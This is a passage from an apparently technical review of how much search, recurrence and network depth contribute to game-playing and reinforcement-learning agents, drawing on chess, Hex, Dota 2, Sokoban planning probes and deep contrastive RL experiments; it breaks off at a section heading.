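The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, in which it had to get every move of the solution right. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, solved 95.6% with search. Memorisation can't explain this result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

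The network's playing strength is harder to measure. Chess strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. The network reached 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. To explain the gap, they suggest that people resign lost positions when programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind because nobody has tested them in games with long time limits. In a tournament among programs, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move was rated 412 points above the network that had learned from it. At that gap, Stockfish would take about 91%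 of the points in games between them.

The network was also bad at finishing games it was winning. Many moves in a winning position have a predicted chance of winning close to 100%, so it could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move and drift towards a draw. Ruoss and colleagues got around this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network gave them all a chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed. The rating is therefore not quite that of a program without search. An agent on a long task could have the same problem if its choices each look fine but don't add up to a plan.

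Extra layers helped only up to about 8. In smaller models with the same number of parameters, puzzle accuracy was 55% with 2 layers, 41% with 4, 80% with 8, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. The 4-layer model did worse than the 2-layer one, so individual scores are only a rough guide. But these results don't suggest that the 32-layer model learned to look further ahead than the 8-layer one.

Newer networks still miss some long combinations. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Miłosz and colleagues report on a 15-layer network made for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The network won all five games against a player rated above 2,100 without searching. It was right on 77% of puzzles with a forced checkmate in four moves. They raised this to 81% by training it further through self-play without search.

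A version that Miłosz and colleagues trained only on puzzles improved the most at tactics, but its chess rating fell by about 260 points. Someone who tests a compressed policy only on a set of hard decisions could easily miss such a loss.

### What search still adds

The programs in the AlphaZero family use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe it for AlphaGo Zero, each simulation works like this:

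1. Starting from the current position, it follows the move with the highest value of Q + U, and repeats this until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree. Q is the move's average result so far. U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the network gives the move and N is how often the search has already tried it.
2. The network evaluates the new position.
3. The program updates Q and N for every move along the path.

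After the last simulation, the program favours the move it has tried most often. Each simulation depends on the counts left by earlier ones, so the chain of dependent steps can become very long. In its first training run, AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move and a network of 20 blocks of layers. If the simulations run one after another, the chain is about 32,000 blocks long, compared with 20 for the network alone.

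The next table compares each network with and without search. The AlphaZero and Leela figures come from the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues. The last row is from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which describes a network with 6.3 million parameters that learned chess in two and a half days on eight GPUs. The rows use different rating scales, so ratings can be compared only within a row.

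| Program | Network alone | With search | Gap | Search per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 | 5 seconds |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 | 400 simulations |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 | 400 simulations |
| Small chess network | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 | 100,000 searches |

AlphaGo Zero's result supports both sides. Without search, its network came within 90 rating points of AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion in 2015 using search and 176 GPUs, so compression had captured a great deal of skill. But the network was still 2,130 points below the full AlphaGo Zero program, which implies that it would win about one game in 200,000 against it, if the rating scale is reliable over so large a gap.

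For AlphaZero and Leela, the "network alone" column gives results for the policy network, which proposes a move directly. Both programs also have a value network, which estimates who is winning. Choosing the move that leads to the position the value network rates highest raised AlphaZero to 1,992 and Leela to 2,418. This adds hardly any serial depth, because the program can evaluate all the resulting positions at once. Part of the gain from search therefore comes from evaluating more positions.

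Better networks haven't made search unnecessary. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that its new transformer design added more than 100 points to Leela, which still searches when it competes. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings for two engines, Stockfish at 3,652 and Leela at 3,444. Both rely on search.

### The exchange rate in Hex

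*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board and each tries to connect their own two sides. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved copies at many stages of training, and had them play each other. On the 9×9 board, he also varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move.

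For a given playing strength, every tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search compute needed by a factor of about fifteen. At that rate, an agent would need about 34 times as much training compute to search one position instead of 64. An agent that searches one position evaluates the board once and then moves, so training would have replaced all of the search.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. For the same reason, replacing search with more training can save compute overall, since an agent trains once but may make billions of moves.

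The exchange rate strongly supports the idea of compression, but only in a setting where compression takes a feasible amount of training compute. Perfect play on a 9×9 board took under three hours of training on one GPU. Each additional row and column multiplied the compute needed by seven, so at that rate a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 times as much. Finding a shortcut can therefore require too much compute even when the shortcut is fast to run.

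Later work has added to this picture but has not settled whether it holds outside board games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similarly steady gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) treats the tradeoff between training and search as well established for board games, but found only limited evidence of the same tradeoff in language models because the experiments are expensive.

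### The search behind the training data

Every network in these comparisons learned, directly or indirectly, from a program that searched. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from Stockfish's estimates. In Hex, a search of 64 positions chose the moves in the training games. Leela's policy network learns to predict how often a search visited each move, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains.

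AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. The network guided a search that usually found better moves than the network had proposed, and training pushed the network towards those moves, which made the next search stronger. Over 40 days, the program played 29 million games against itself and updated the network 3.1 million times, with each update building on the one before. The finished network picks a move in one pass, but that pass depends on more than a month of sequential computation during training.

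The self-play experiment by Miłosz and colleagues comes closest to learning without search, though its starting network had learned from searches. The extra training mostly taught the network to choose winning moves that it had already ranked second or third. It recovered no solutions to which the original network had given less than about a 5% probability. This suggests that it is hard for a policy without search to discover moves that it didn't learn from its teacher. The result doesn't prove that search is indispensable, because the training was short (about 2,000 steps) and the method deliberately kept the network close to the original.

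Moving the serial computation into training works well in chess, where the rules never change, a program can simulate any line of play exactly, and a good estimate of a move's value takes 50 milliseconds. A coding agent has no comparable program to learn from. If judging one edit took an hour of building and testing, 15.3 billion judgements would take about 1.7 million years of machine time. The agent would therefore have to learn from far fewer examples or do more of the computation when it acts.

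## Recurrent agents in reinforcement learning and what they compute

An agent that needs extra computation when it acts can do it in a recurrent state, and several famous game-playing agents have one. This state can store facts the agent no longer observes and carry an unfinished computation from one time step to the next. Using the state only for storage is weak evidence that agents need serial depth, because a transformer can look up old observations instead.

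### LSTMs in game-playing agents

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five characters, in which each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five's network, which is mostly one LSTM layer with 4,096 units. That layer holds 84% of the roughly 159 million parameters. A separate copy of the network controls each character.

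The agent chose about 20,000 actions in a 45-minute game, so information from the opening could pass through thousands of LSTM updates, but the newest observation passed through only one.

Training backpropagated through only 16 time steps of the chain of updates, or 2.1 seconds of play. But the discount factor was 1 − 1/6,300, which gives a reward 14 minutes away about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The network learned a value function alongside the policy, so an action could get credit for raising the agent's expected future reward long before that reward arrived.

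Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for plans in the LSTM's state, reasoning that it was one of the few things that could keep the agent's actions consistent over long stretches of a game. They trained small networks, called decoders, to read the state and predict events such as the destruction of a tower. The decoders predicted such events 30 to 90 seconds ahead, or about 225 to 675 actions. In one game against the champions, they indicated an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it.

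If the state did contain plans, they came from training on sequences of 16 time steps, whereas Keiblinger expects planning to require at least 100,000 frames. But a decoder can predict correctly even if the state contains no plan, just as a spectator can often tell which tower will fall next. The decoders also predicted what the enemy team would destroy. Raiman and colleagues didn't alter the state to see whether the team's behaviour would change.

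AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, also sees only part of the map. It ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues say that it uses an LSTM "to deal with partial observability". They measured the effect of several other components, including a transformer that processes the list of units, but not that of the LSTM.

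R2D2, an agent for Atari and three-dimensional maze games, was the first to exceed human-level scores in 52 of 57 Atari games. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski and colleagues focus on a practical problem with recurrence. By the time the agent trains on its stored experience, the network's weights have changed and the stored hidden states are out of date. They tested the effects of this problem and used the results to develop a better training method. But high Atari scores don't by themselves show that an agent needs a recurrent state. In *RLBenchNet*, a comparison of network designs, Smirnov and Gu (2025) found that a feedforward network that saw the last four frames did about as well as an LSTM at the Atari game Breakout.

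### Recurrent networks and transformers under partial observation

Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* that transformers are a poor choice for agents that see only part of the state. To support this, they turn any finite automaton into a decision problem in which the agent sees one input symbol at each time step and must say at the end whether the automaton would accept the whole sequence. Only a correct answer earns a reward, so an agent that could solve every partially observed problem could also track every automaton. If automata are as hard to track as the five cups, a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't track them over sequences of every length.

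They also use the fact that ordinary attention averages over its inputs, so changing one earlier input among n changes the final output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. If the policy responds smoothly to that output, it cannot tell an odd number of ones from an even number once the input is long enough. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action can avoid this limit, because a tiny difference can change which action scores highest.

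The theory has little bearing on the usual test environments. Lu and colleagues know of no environment with discrete states that is as hard as their most difficult automata. Most tests of pure memory are far easier, because the agent only has to retrieve a few old observations and combine them with the current one.

Their experiments bear more directly on the choice of network. They trained simulated robots to move while hiding either their positions or their velocities. They compared a transformer, an LSTM and a linear recurrent unit, whose state follows the rule

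xₜ = Λxₜ₋₁ + Buₜ.

Here uₜ is the new input, B is a matrix of weights, and Λ multiplies each number in the state by its own constant. The table gives normalised scores, where higher is better.

| Robot and what it senses | Linear recurrent unit | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, velocities | 30 | 7 | 9 |
| Ant, positions | 81 | 6 | 38 |
| Cheetah, velocities | 97 | 98 | 69 |
| Cheetah, positions | 110 | 113 | 89 |
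| Hopper, velocities | 94 | 83 | 14 |
| Hopper, positions | 148 | 184 | 24 |
| Walker, velocities | 62 | 12 | 22 |
| Walker, positions | 79 | 95 | 50 |
| Average | 88 | 75 | 39 |

When the robots could sense everything, the three networks scored about the same, so the transformer's weakness came from the missing information. In the results Lu and colleagues report, the LSTM scored below the transformer on three of the eight tasks, although they write that both recurrent networks beat it on all eight. Scores also varied a lot between the five training runs for each task.

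The linear unit's success is evidence against the serial-depth explanation, because its linear updates leave it nearly as shallow as the transformer. It more likely succeeds because its form suits the task from the start. A robot can estimate a missing velocity from a weighted sum of its recent positions, and a linear update computes such sums. On two tests of long-term memory, the linear unit also roughly matched the transformer, and both did far better than the LSTM.

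Smirnov and Gu compared seven designs with about the same number of parameters and the same learning algorithm, and no design was best on every task. In a pole-balancing task with hidden velocities, the LSTM and a feedforward network that saw the last four observations both did very well. In a spacecraft-landing task with hidden velocities, the same feedforward network and two transformers did best, while the LSTM levelled off at a lower score.

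In Smirnov and Gu's hardest memory task, the agent sees only a 3-by-3 patch of a grid. It has to remember an object from the start and choose the matching one at the end of a corridor. Mamba-2 came close to a perfect score, and the two transformers also learned the task. The LSTM and a similar recurrent network, the GRU, learned nothing useful. Both had only one recurrent layer and little tuning, so larger versions may not fail. Still, the designs that did best on long memory in both comparisons can all process a sequence in parallel.

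### A puzzle with nothing to remember

The best evidence that a recurrent state can do more than store past observations comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board at every step, so it doesn't need to remember hidden facts. If a recurrent state improves its play, it must help in some other way.

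Sokoban on boards of unlimited size is PSPACE-complete, but the standard test levels are small. They have four boxes and an open area of at most 8 by 8 squares, so the boxes and player can be arranged in at most about 38 million ways for any given set of walls.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, built a network for such puzzles called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its state is laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for every square in every layer. To update a square, a layer reads the state at that square and at its neighbours. The main version has three layers and runs all three of them three times before each action. If f is one run through the layers, called a tick, and iₜ is the encoded board, the new state is

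sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ).

Each action therefore follows nine sequential layer updates. The repeated ticks are a form of looping, and carrying the state over to the next move is recurrence over time.

Guez and colleagues trained the network by model-free reinforcement learning, so they gave it neither the rules of the game nor a search procedure. The table shows the share of new levels each network solved.

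| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep feedforward network | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A, which simulates possible futures | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without the board layout | 5% | 74% |

The DRC learned much faster than the others, although the ResNet almost caught up. Recurrence alone was not enough, since the LSTM without the board layout did worse than both feedforward networks.

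The DRC also generalised to situations outside its training. With seven boxes instead of four, its success rate dropped by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a version with one layer and one tick. A network that had memorised its training levels would probably have done much worse.

### Why waiting helps

Guez and colleagues then made trained networks wait before their first move. The board stayed the same while the networks kept updating their state. With up to ten waiting steps, the DRC solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. An LSTM without the board layout didn't improve.

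The DRC normally makes nine layer updates before its first move, and ten waiting steps raise this to 99. The extra updates matter because most information in the DRC spreads by one square per update, although a shortcut also sends a summary of the whole board to every square. A long route around several walls can therefore take more than nine updates to work out.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and examined levels that it solved with six waiting steps but failed without them. When the network didn't wait, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early, which often blocked the other boxes. Waiting gave it time to find a solution for all four boxes before making a push it couldn't undo. The benefit was greatest on levels with long solutions and shrank slightly after 16 waiting steps.

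The choice of test levels may make this effect larger than it would be elsewhere. Guez and colleagues kept only levels for the medium set that a small DRC had failed ten times with its state reset at every step. A network that can't carry work over from one move to the next is therefore likely to fail on these levels.

### Reading and changing the plan

Better play after a wait suggests planning but doesn't prove it. Two research groups therefore used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict some fact from the network's activations.

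Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the next box to leave that square would move. Together, these directions form a plan for the boxes. On the hardest set of levels, the probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This excludes the first five steps of each game, when the plan was still forming.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the activations. To make the probe predict "up" at a given square, they added just enough of the probe's weight vector to push its score for "up" above a chosen threshold, and set the scores for the other directions to zero. The box then moved in the new direction 49% of the time. In many of the failures, the change would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. The success rate was 82.5% when redirecting the box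 in at least one of the three other directions counted as a success. The same method rarely worked on the player's movements, which suggests that the plan is mainly about the boxes.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed a separately trained DRC. One probe predicted where a box would go when it left a square, and the other predicted from which side the player would enter a square. Each probe read the activations at only one square and had 160 parameters, so it could hardly have computed a solution by itself. Probes that read the board directly did far worse.

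They then tried to make the agent follow a worse plan in levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last of the three layers, the player took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases, and it pushed a box the long way round in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 28% and 4% of cases, respectively. The probes also showed that the rest of the plan had changed to fit the new route.

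To watch the plan develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which added 15 ticks. Over those ticks, the plan that the probes read from the state predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. They also tested copies of the network from the first 50 million steps of training, and the copies with clearer plans in their activations gained more from waiting. This correlation links the plan to the extra success, although both may simply have improved with training.

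### An agent that walks in circles

The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied also gained time to compute by sometimes walking in a small loop, returning to the same place without touching a box. Each step subtracts 0.1 points from the score, and the loop brings the board no closer to a solution. But finishing a level adds 10 points, so a two-step loop is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than two percentage points.

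Several results suggest that most loops serve to give the agent more time to compute. Loops usually start within the first five steps of a level, when a mistake can do the most damage. Plans were also worse when a loop began, with the probe's accuracy score at 51%, compared with 68% at similar moments without a loop. During loops, the score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 otherwise. Making the agent wait six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early loops.

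Taufeeque and colleagues also replaced loops with waits of the same length. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps. They also retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agent stood still, while the total number of steps in loops and waits stayed roughly constant. A small share of loops may still be accidents.

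Like a chain of thought, the loops give the agent extra steps of computation before it chooses an action. But the intermediate results stay in activations, which people can read only with probes, so every loop adds opaque serial depth by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure.

### How the plan grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. The state has three layers, each with 32 numbers per square, which makes 96 "channels" that each cover the whole board. They identified 59 of these as path channels, where a high value at a square means, for example, that a box there will move right.

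Suppose a box is six squares to the left of its target, in the same row. The plan develops like this:

1. The network detects the box and the target, and switches on the "right" channel at squares next to each of them.
2. At each update, the weights between channels spread this activity by one square, to the right from the box and to the left from the target. The two pieces meet after about three updates.
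3. If a wall is in the way, its square gets a negative value. The same weights carry the negative value back along the path and erase the last few squares, so that another route can form.
4. If two paths conflict, the one with the stronger activity suppresses the other.

The weights that continue a path straight ahead are larger than those that turn it, so paths tend to turn only when they can't go straight. Some channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later moves, which lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

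Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. Bush and colleagues compare it to a search that starts from both ends and follows several paths in parallel, and they point to cases in which the network drops a promising route that turns out to be blocked. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search more narrowly as generating several plans, predicting how well each would turn out and picking the best. They found no sign of such predictions in the activations, though they had low confidence that none existed. The weights fit a middle view, in which paths compete by the strength of their activity, without a separate estimate of each plan's value.

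The procedure has limits that extra time doesn't remove. After Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards, it solved zigzag corridors on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however much time it had. In the 2025 study, multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 allowed the network to solve a 40-by-40 level. The network therefore seems to fail on large boards because activity fades along long paths.

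In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the agent needs the plan from its previous moves. At each step, they erased what the path channels had carried over and recomputed the channels' values from the latest observation alone. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Since the whole board is visible at every step, this is strong evidence that the trained agent uses its state to carry a computation from one move to the next.

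### Would a feedforward network plan too?

Wiping the state shows that this agent depends on recurrence. Training gave it a procedure that runs over several moves, but a network trained without recurrence might have learned a different one. The ResNet keeps nothing between moves, yet it solved 96% of the ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan in a ResNet's activations that influenced its moves, and Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet.

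The results show that model-free training can produce an agent that plans in its recurrent state and uses extra time well, but not that a feedforward network of the same depth couldn't match it. Such a comparison would have to count the waiting steps. After five of them, the DRC has made 54 layer updates before its first move, so a feedforward network would need 54 layers to be as deep. The number of different layers also matters less than one might expect. Guez and colleagues found that nine layers run once did only slightly better on medium levels than three layers run three times, although both versions kept a state between moves.

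It is also unclear how far the findings extend beyond grid puzzles. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man, but that game is also played on a grid. They leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban suits the DRC well because the network's state has the same layout as the board and each push moves a box to a neighbouring square, so the network can represent a plan at the matching positions in its state. A coding agent's file system has no such layout, so a network that planned edits and commands in its hidden state would need another way to represent them.

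## Experiments that vary the depth of a policy

The Sokoban planner had a memory and a board-shaped state that most competing models lacked, so its success isn't a clean test of depth. Two sets of experiments are cleaner tests because they keep the task and the learning algorithm fixed and change how much the network computes before each action. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained feedforward networks of up to 1,024 layers. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, ran one small block up to ten times with the same weights. Neither network carries a state from one action to the next, so all the extra depth is used within single decisions.

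### Learning to reach goals without rewards

Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers, and earlier attempts to add more brought little benefit. One likely reason is that a single reward at the end of a long attempt gives a large network little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore used contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.

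The agent receives a goal, such as a position to reach, but no demonstrations. From a recorded attempt, training takes a state s, the action a that the agent took there, and a state g that it reached later in the same attempt. One network, φ, turns s and a into a list of 64 numbers, and another, ψ, does the same for g. The score is

f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖,

which is highest when the two lists are close together. (The paper's formula lacks the minus sign, but without it training would push matching pairs apart.) Training also scores goals from other attempts and minimises

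loss = −log [ exp f(s, a, g) / Σⱼ exp f(s, a, gⱼ) ],

where the sum covers the true goal and the others. If the true goal is at distance 1 and two others are at distances 3 and 4, the fraction is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If all three were equally far away, the loss would be 1.10. Even a failed attempt provides examples, because the agent always ends up somewhere.

The two networks together form the critic. The policy is a third network that learns to choose actions the critic scores highly for the current goal.

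### From 4 layers to 1,024

Deep networks are hard to train because the learning signal has to travel back through every layer. Wang and colleagues grouped the layers into blocks of four, each of which adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ).

The additions let the signal bypass the blocks. Each layer also rescales its numbers to a standard range (layer normalisation) and applies Swish, a smooth activation function. Removing the normalisation made performance much worse, and replacing Swish with ReLU, the more common function that sets negative numbers to zero, made depth help less.

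The experiments covered ten simulated tasks with a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each score below is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 | 2.5× |
| Arm, picking from a bin | 38 | 219 | 5.7× |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× |
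| Ant, U4 maze | 11 | 286 | 25× |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 | 52× |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 | 50× |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051× |

Most of the gains are between 2-fold and 50-fold, but the largest ratios come from tasks on which the 4-layer network achieved almost nothing. Even after a thousandfold improvement, the humanoid in the big maze was near its goal for only 59 steps in 1,000.

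Depth helped more than width in all three tasks where the two were compared. Doubling a 4-layer network of 256 units per layer to eight layers worked better than widening it to 2,048 units per layer. The wide network was far larger, because the number of parameters grows with the square of the width but only in proportion to the depth. It had about 35 million parameters, while a network with 32 layers of 256 units has about 2 million. Total computation therefore can't explain the gains from depth.

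Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers in the ant's big maze and 64 in the humanoid's U-shaped maze. With 4 layers the humanoid threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, it still struggled and fell with 64 layers, but with 256 it vaulted over the wall instead of walking around it. Some of the sudden gains in performance may come from how the task is scored, since a humanoid that gradually gets better at balancing scores nothing until it reaches the goal.

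In the U-shaped maze, scores kept rising up to 1,024 layers, although only the critic was that deep. Wang and colleagues kept the policy at 512 layers because its training became unstable. Training took about 3 hours with 4 layers, 17 hours with 64 and 134 hours with 1,024. In *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, d'Oleire Uquillas reports that the study won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

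### Depth for learning and depth for acting

These experiments deepened both the critic and the policy, but the trained agent uses only the policy to act. When Wang and colleagues varied the two depths separately, the critic's mattered more for the humanoid and for easy pushing, and the policy's mattered more in the ant's big maze. Part of the benefit therefore comes from better training rather than from longer computation before each action.

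The mazes give little reason to think that each decision needs a long chain of steps. The ant observes the same 29 quantities in every maze, and none of them show the walls, so the network has to store the layout in its weights during training. Depth helped it store the layout. In the U4 maze, the 4-layer critic rated positions by their straight-line distance to the goal, even when a wall was in the way, while the 64-layer critic's ratings followed the corridor.

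The strongest evidence that policies don't need to be deep comes from the humanoid mazes. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, used a network of ordinary size on these mazes and did about as well as the 64-layer contrastive agent, in less than a fifth of the training time. A small network can evidently represent a policy that good, although contrastive learning needed a deep network to find one.

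Wang and colleagues found no gains beyond four layers for SAC or two other temporal-difference algorithms. These algorithms adjust each estimate of future reward towards the estimate for the next state. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that critics trained this way got much worse at 33 million and 139 million parameters, especially without residual connections.

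Greater depth also mostly failed to help contrastive learning when the agent learned from a fixed dataset instead of its own attempts. Going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three such tasks and slightly improved it in the third.

Later experiments confirm that depth helps contrastive agents but cast doubt on how much they need. The agent in *Arrive and Survive* (2026) also learns from a signal that it has failed, for example by falling. With 8 layers, it matched or beat the original method with 64 layers on every task in the depth comparison. *ANCRe* (2026) adjusts the shortcut connections between layers during training, which let a 16-layer network match or beat a 64-layer one. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) kept depth the same but had the networks handle three actions at a time instead of one, which raised success rates by an average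 of 93% on similar tasks. If 8 or 16 layers can match the performance of 64, these tasks do not require 64 layers of dependent computation.

### What a policy can't do in limited time

Ghugare and colleagues start from theory. Their Policy Hierarchy Theorem implies, for example, that there is an environment in which some policy that takes about n³ steps on an observation of n bits is optimal, while every policy limited to about n² steps does arbitrarily worse. The environment works like this:

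1. The observation contains the code of a program, followed by padding.
2. A referee runs that program on the observation for a limited number of steps. If the program finishes, the correct action is the opposite of the one it chose.
3. A wrong action costs R points, and the episode ends.

A fast policy is itself a program, so it eventually receives an observation that contains its own code. If the padding is long enough, the referee has time to run that code to completion, and any action the policy takes is wrong.

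Unlike Liu and colleagues' theorem about the two circuits, this theorem doesn't depend on an unproven assumption. But it guarantees a mistake only when the policy observes its own code. If programs could have up to 100 bits, that could be as rare as one observation in 2.5 × 10³⁰, and the policy does "arbitrarily worse" only because R can be arbitrarily large. The theorem also counts the steps of a machine that performs one operation at a time, regardless of whether parallel hardware could perform many of them at once, so it is about the amount of computation, not serial depth.

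Their second theorem covers tasks with a longer horizon than those in training. Each correct action removes one symbol of padding, a mistake ends the episode, and the agent earns a reward only when no padding is left. Because the training tasks have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a fast policy can memorise the answers. It then fails on infinitely many longer tasks that a slower policy could solve. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the general solution, since a slower policy can memorise the answers too.

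### A block that runs ten times

For their experiments, Ghugare and colleagues built a looped network around what they call an interpolation recurrent unit. It receives an encoded observation x and starts from a state c₀ of zeros. Each round computes

fᵢ = σ(FORGET[x, tanh cᵢ])

Iᵢ = tanh(INPUT[x, tanh cᵢ])

cᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ ⊙ cᵢ + (1 − fᵢ) ⊙ Iᵢ.

FORGET and INPUT are single layers of weights, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. I is the proposed new state, and the gate f determines how much of the old state to keep. For example, if an entry of the old state is 0.2, its proposed value is 0.8 and its gate is 0.75, then the new entry is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. The full network also adds the old state back after each round. A final layer turns the last state into an action or an estimate of its value.

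They compared a network that looped this unit ten times with two feedforward networks. The plain network had about as many parameters as the looped one but fewer layers. The residual network had about the same effective depth as the looped one, but each layer had its own weights, so on the box tasks it had 3 million parameters while the looped network had 500,000.

In the boxpick tasks, an agent carries boxes to targets on a 6-by-6 grid. In lights-out, pressing a switch flips it and its neighbours, and the agent must produce a given pattern. The table shows the percentage of training tasks solved.

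| Task | Looped, after 10% of training | Residual, after 10% | Looped, final | Residual, final | Plain, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boxpick-exact-4 | 88 | 46 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 34 |
| boxpick-exact-3 | 89 | 77 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 60 |
| boxpick-gen-4-2 | 96 | 69 | 99 | 83 | 64 |
| lights-out 3×3 | 65 | 44 | 100 | 84 | 0.5 |
| lights-out 4×5 | 31 | 0.5 | 72 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

On the two "exact" box tasks, the residual network learned more slowly but reached almost the same final performance. Ghugare and colleagues tuned its learning rate separately for these tasks but used one learning rate for all networks on lights-out, so tuning might narrow the gap there too.

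The large gap on the 4×5 board is also weak evidence about serial depth, because lights-out doesn't need much. The order of the presses doesn't matter, and pressing a switch twice undoes the first press, so a solution is just a set of switches. On a 4×5 board, each pattern has exactly one solution. A switch belongs to it if an odd number of certain lights are wrong, and a network can check whether the number is odd for up to 20 lights in five rounds of pairwise combination. The residual network had 20 hidden layers, so a lack of depth can't explain why it learned nothing. The looped network may instead learn such tasks more easily, as the LSTM did when Ebrahimi and colleagues trained networks to tell odd from even.

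Extra rounds did help the looped network itself. On the hardest tasks, going from one round to ten improved performance up to tenfold, though it often peaked at five. The box-moving agents learned by temporal differences, so the limit Wang and colleagues found for such algorithms doesn't apply to all of them. On a set of robot tasks with fixed datasets, extra rounds helped much more with handling objects than with navigating mazes.

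### Longer tasks and fewer rounds

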